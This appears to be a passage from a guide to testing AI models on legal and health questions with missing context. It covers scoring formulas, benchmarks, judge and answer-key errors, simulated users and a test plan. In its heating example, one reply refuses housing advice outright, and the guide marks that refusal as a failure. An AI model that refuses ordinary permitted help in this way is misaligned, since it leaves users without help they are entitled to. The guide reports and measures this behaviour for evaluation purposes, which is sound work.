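Both tests use a score called F2, which treats missing a fact as worse than listing an unnecessary one. If *P* is the share of listed facts that really are missing and *R* is the share of missing facts that the model lists, then

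F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The best score on *InsufficiencyBench* was 0.46. F2 suits a checklist for a lawyer, but it is too lenient about unnecessary questions for a conversation. In the goat case, a model that asks for six facts, including the two that matter, has *P* = 1/3 and *R* = 1 and scores 0.71. One that asks only for the state has *P* = 1 and *R* = 1/2 and scores 0.56. The first model scores higher even though it asks the farmhands four unnecessary questions. A team that uses F2 should also report *P*.

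### Scoring replies about broken heating

In their September 2026 paper, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose marking whether a current, applicable source supports each important legal claim and whether the assistant chose a suitable kind of response. In their question about broken heating, the tenant asks how many days there are to file a claim. The three replies they wrote received these marks.

| Reply | Avoids invented sources and stays on topic | Claims have legal support | Suitable response |
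|---|---|---|---|
| gives everyone a deadline of 30 days | pass | fail | fail |
| refuses to give legal advice about housing | pass | pass | fail |
| offers general repair steps and asks for the location and the date of notice | pass | pass | pass |

All three responses would pass a check for invented sources, including the one that could make the tenant miss a deadline. The refusal passes the check for legal support because it makes no claim about housing law, but it fails as a response because it leaves out the general repair steps.

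For the last column, Taranukhin and Shwartz compare the acts in a reply with those in the answer key. If the key for the heating question lists "narrow" and "ask", a reply that says "You have 30 days. Where do you live?" gets an F1 of 0.5, because it contains "answer" and "ask" and so matches one of the two. But they also propose a veto that gives a reply zero if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law on a high-risk question.

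They propose elsewhere that a reply with a useful question and an overclaim should get limited credit. The reply about 30 days fits both this rule and the one that gives zero, so a team has to decide which applies. A zero seems right for deadlines, since the tenant may read the 30-day figure and ignore the question.

Risk weights keep harmless claims from masking a dangerous one in the error rate. Suppose a reply contains four correct background statements with a weight of 1 each and an unsupported deadline with a weight of 6. The error rate is 20% if all five claims count equally, but 60% (6/10) when they are weighted.

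### Health questions with missing context

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn, with negative totals counted as zero.

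Context-seeking is one of HealthBench's seven themes. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, conversations in this theme check whether a model notices that key information is missing and seeks the most informative context. HealthBench can also reward a reply for not seeking unnecessary context. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a reply earns 5 points for this after a clinician reports that the oxygen level of a patient with tuberculosis is falling rapidly.

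The latest scores are for context awareness, a broader category that also includes fitting advice to the user's role and region. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and tested 18 models. Context awareness had the lowest average of the five categories, at 0.379 out of 1. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 0.674, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 0.610 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.557. These scores shouldn't be compared with those on the original English version, because the researchers changed many of the criteria.

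Developers report that their models are getting better at asking for context. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model trained to question patients, reports an overall HealthBench score of 65.1 out of 100 and especially large gains over the previous version in context seeking. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared model responses with responses that other physicians had written without AI. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek needed context than the physicians or older models did. Both companies assessed their own products, and the physicians on OpenAI's panel judged responses but did not track what patients did next.

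A small difference in the marking criteria can change whether a model has to ask. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) examined 180 HealthBench conversations in which the need for emergency care depended on missing facts. One version of the criterion requires the model to look for the missing risk factors before it decides. Another also accepts an answer that sets out what to do in each case. Even a good answer of that kind would fail under the first version, so a team should choose which version to use before it starts marking.

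HealthBench also scores only the last reply in each conversation, according to the marking instructions reprinted in *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A model can earn credit for asking where a patient lives, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it then gives the right emergency number.

### Faults in the judge and the answer key

A test can contain the same unstated assumptions as an assistant. In one case from Hisada and colleagues, a person in Japan has chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly says to call 119. The case was originally Brazilian, and the machine-translated answer key still required a Brazilian emergency number. The reply scored 0.51 with that key and 0.84 with a version physicians had adapted for Japan. Of 54 replies from the 18 models, none met the translated criterion for calling an ambulance, while 48 met the adapted one.

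The models' overall ranking hardly changed, so the mistakes would have been easy to miss. A team that translates its test should have someone who knows the local rules check every answer.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. Flathers and colleagues had three language models mark replies to mental health questions from 20 models, including the judges themselves. The judges ranked the 20 models almost identically, but Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 0.077 above the average and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 0.045 below it. A typical set of replies would score about 0.60 with Gemini and 0.48 with Claude. With a pass mark of 0.55, whether they passed would depend on the judge, so the team should keep the same judge from one test to the next.

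Model judges also don't always agree with themselves or with people. When Hisada and colleagues had a model mark the same replies twice against the same criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. In *LexPilot*, the judge agreed with legal experts on completeness in 93% of cases, and on whether a question asked for a missing fact in 89%.

Errors of this size matter most when the team is measuring something rare. Suppose an assistant asks unnecessarily in 3% of complete conversations, and the judge gets 7% of its verdicts wrong in each direction. The judge will report 0.03 × 0.93 + 0.97 × 0.07 = 9.6%, which is more than three times the true rate. If people have marked enough of the same replies to establish the judge's error rates, the team can correct for them:

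true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.096 − 0.07) / (0.93 − 0.07), or 3%. It is often simpler to have a person check every conversation where the judge found an unnecessary question.

Judges can be bad at checking legal support for the same reasons that assistants are bad at providing it. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that a judge may accept a source that doesn't support the claim because it is on the right topic. They want experts to confirm the verdicts on high-risk claims.

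### Faults in the simulated user

An assistant can fail a test because the simulated user didn't answer properly, or pass because the user revealed too much. *LexPilot* includes a check of the simulated user that other teams could use. For 72 cases, experts wrote a direct question about a missing fact, an indirect one in everyday language, and a broad one that only mentioned the legal topic. They also repeated the direct question after removing the fact from the simulator's information.

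The simulated user answered 94.4% of the direct questions and 91.7% of the indirect ones correctly and sufficiently. It revealed too much in reply to 5.6% of the broad questions. When the fact had been deleted from its profile, it properly said it didn't have it 93.1% of the time. For deposits, the direct question might be "Which state was the home in?", the indirect one "Whose courts would deal with this?" and the broad one "Does jurisdiction matter here?" The fourth version would repeat the direct question with the state deleted from the profile.

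Cooperative users make the test too easy. *LexPilot* also tried users who were vague at first and users who gave a wrong or incomplete answer and corrected it a turn later. Claude Opus 5's score for predicting verdicts fell from 0.518 to 0.478 with the vague users and to 0.450 with those who corrected themselves. *DLawBench* warns that testing a model only with cooperative, well-informed clients overestimates its ability. It also found that models may accept a client's misunderstanding of the law as a premise. A test could therefore include a Texan who has the deadline wrong and writes, "I know he has 21 days, so is he late?"

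### Languages and countries

A good average can hide a group for whom the assistant works badly. An assistant that handles 93% of 900 English conversations correctly but only 63% of 100 Spanish ones still scores 90% overall. The team should report each measure separately for every language and country, and for places within a country that have their own rules, such as Scotland or Texas.

Wang and Suresh found a language gap, so the test has to vary language and place independently, as the training examples do. It should include the same question in several languages, with the place left out and the same hidden location for every version. For example, a tenant who rented in Houston should get an answer based on Texas law whether they ask in Spanish or Chinese.

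Scores from small groups of conversations are imprecise. If an assistant scores 90% on 50 conversations, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and with 20 conversations it is about 13. Ten versions of one deposit question also provide less evidence than ten different questions, because an assistant that knows the rule will tend to get all ten versions right.

### Trials with real users

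Tests with simulated users can't measure whether real people understand a question, trust it or close the page. In ordinary use, however, the team rarely knows the correct answer because it doesn't know where each person rented.

The writing exercise from *LexPilot* suggests a way round this. Participants read a short file about an invented tenant, with a lease, a moving date and a letter from the landlord. They put the file away, ask the assistant for help in their own words, and then write down what they would do. The team knows the right answer, but the participants choose what to mention and may forget or misunderstand things, as real tenants do. Participants should be able to reopen the file if the assistant suggests checking it, so that the trial also covers questions such as "Does your lease mention rent stabilisation?"

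The team randomly assigns participants to the old or new assistant and compares how many end up with the right deadline, how many stop before they get an answer, and how long they take. If the team expects answers for the wrong jurisdiction to fall from 20% to 10%, it needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

After release, people with legal training can label a random sample of real conversations to count how many lack a deciding fact. If 50 of 500 do, the share is 10%, give or take 2.6 points. The team can then use its own measured share in the formula for necessary questions.

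### A small test plan

A team could start with 100 questions about rent, work, tax, benefits, health and voting whose answers depend on place, date or status. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that each legal test question takes 30 to 60 minutes of expert work. At that rate, 100 questions would take 50 to 100 hours. The team would write two incomplete and two complete versions of each question, add the other conversations described below, and keep all of them out of training.

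| Conversations | Number | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| a fact is missing and the user knows it | 200 | ask for it, or answer for each case |
| a fact is missing and the user is unsure, refuses or gives a wrong answer first | 50 | ask, then adapt to the reply |
| all the facts are there | 200 | answer |
| the answer is the same everywhere | 50 | answer |

At least a third of the conversations should be in languages other than English, and no country should account for more than a third of the places. The team saves the official sources with their dates, so that a right answer isn't marked wrong because the law later changed.

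These pass marks are a matter of judgement, and each team should fix its own before it sees any results.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| asks for the deciding fact or covers every likely case when one is missing | at least 90% |
| asks when nothing is missing | at most 6 of 250 |
| questions that obtain the fact from users who know it | at least 90% |
| correct final answers when a fact was missing | within 5 points of the complete versions |
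| answers for the wrong place without naming the place | at most 2% |
| unsupported deadlines for appeals, evictions and other high-risk matters | none |
| results for each language and country | within 10 points of the overall figure |

The limit of 6 unnecessary questions in 250 conversations is strict because an assistant can do better in a test than its true rate, just by chance. If it asks 6 or fewer, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Finding no unsupported deadlines in 250 conversations still leaves room for a true rate of about 1.2%, so people should keep checking high-risk answers after release.

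The combination of failures shows what to fix. If the assistant asks at the right times but rarely obtains the fact, its questions need better wording. If it obtains the fact and still gives the wrong deadline, it needs better search or more practice in applying rules. If it also fails on the complete versions, more training in asking won't help.

The team should repeat the test whenever it switches the underlying model, even to a newer one. Flathers and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored slightly lower on mental health conversations than an earlier model from the same developer.
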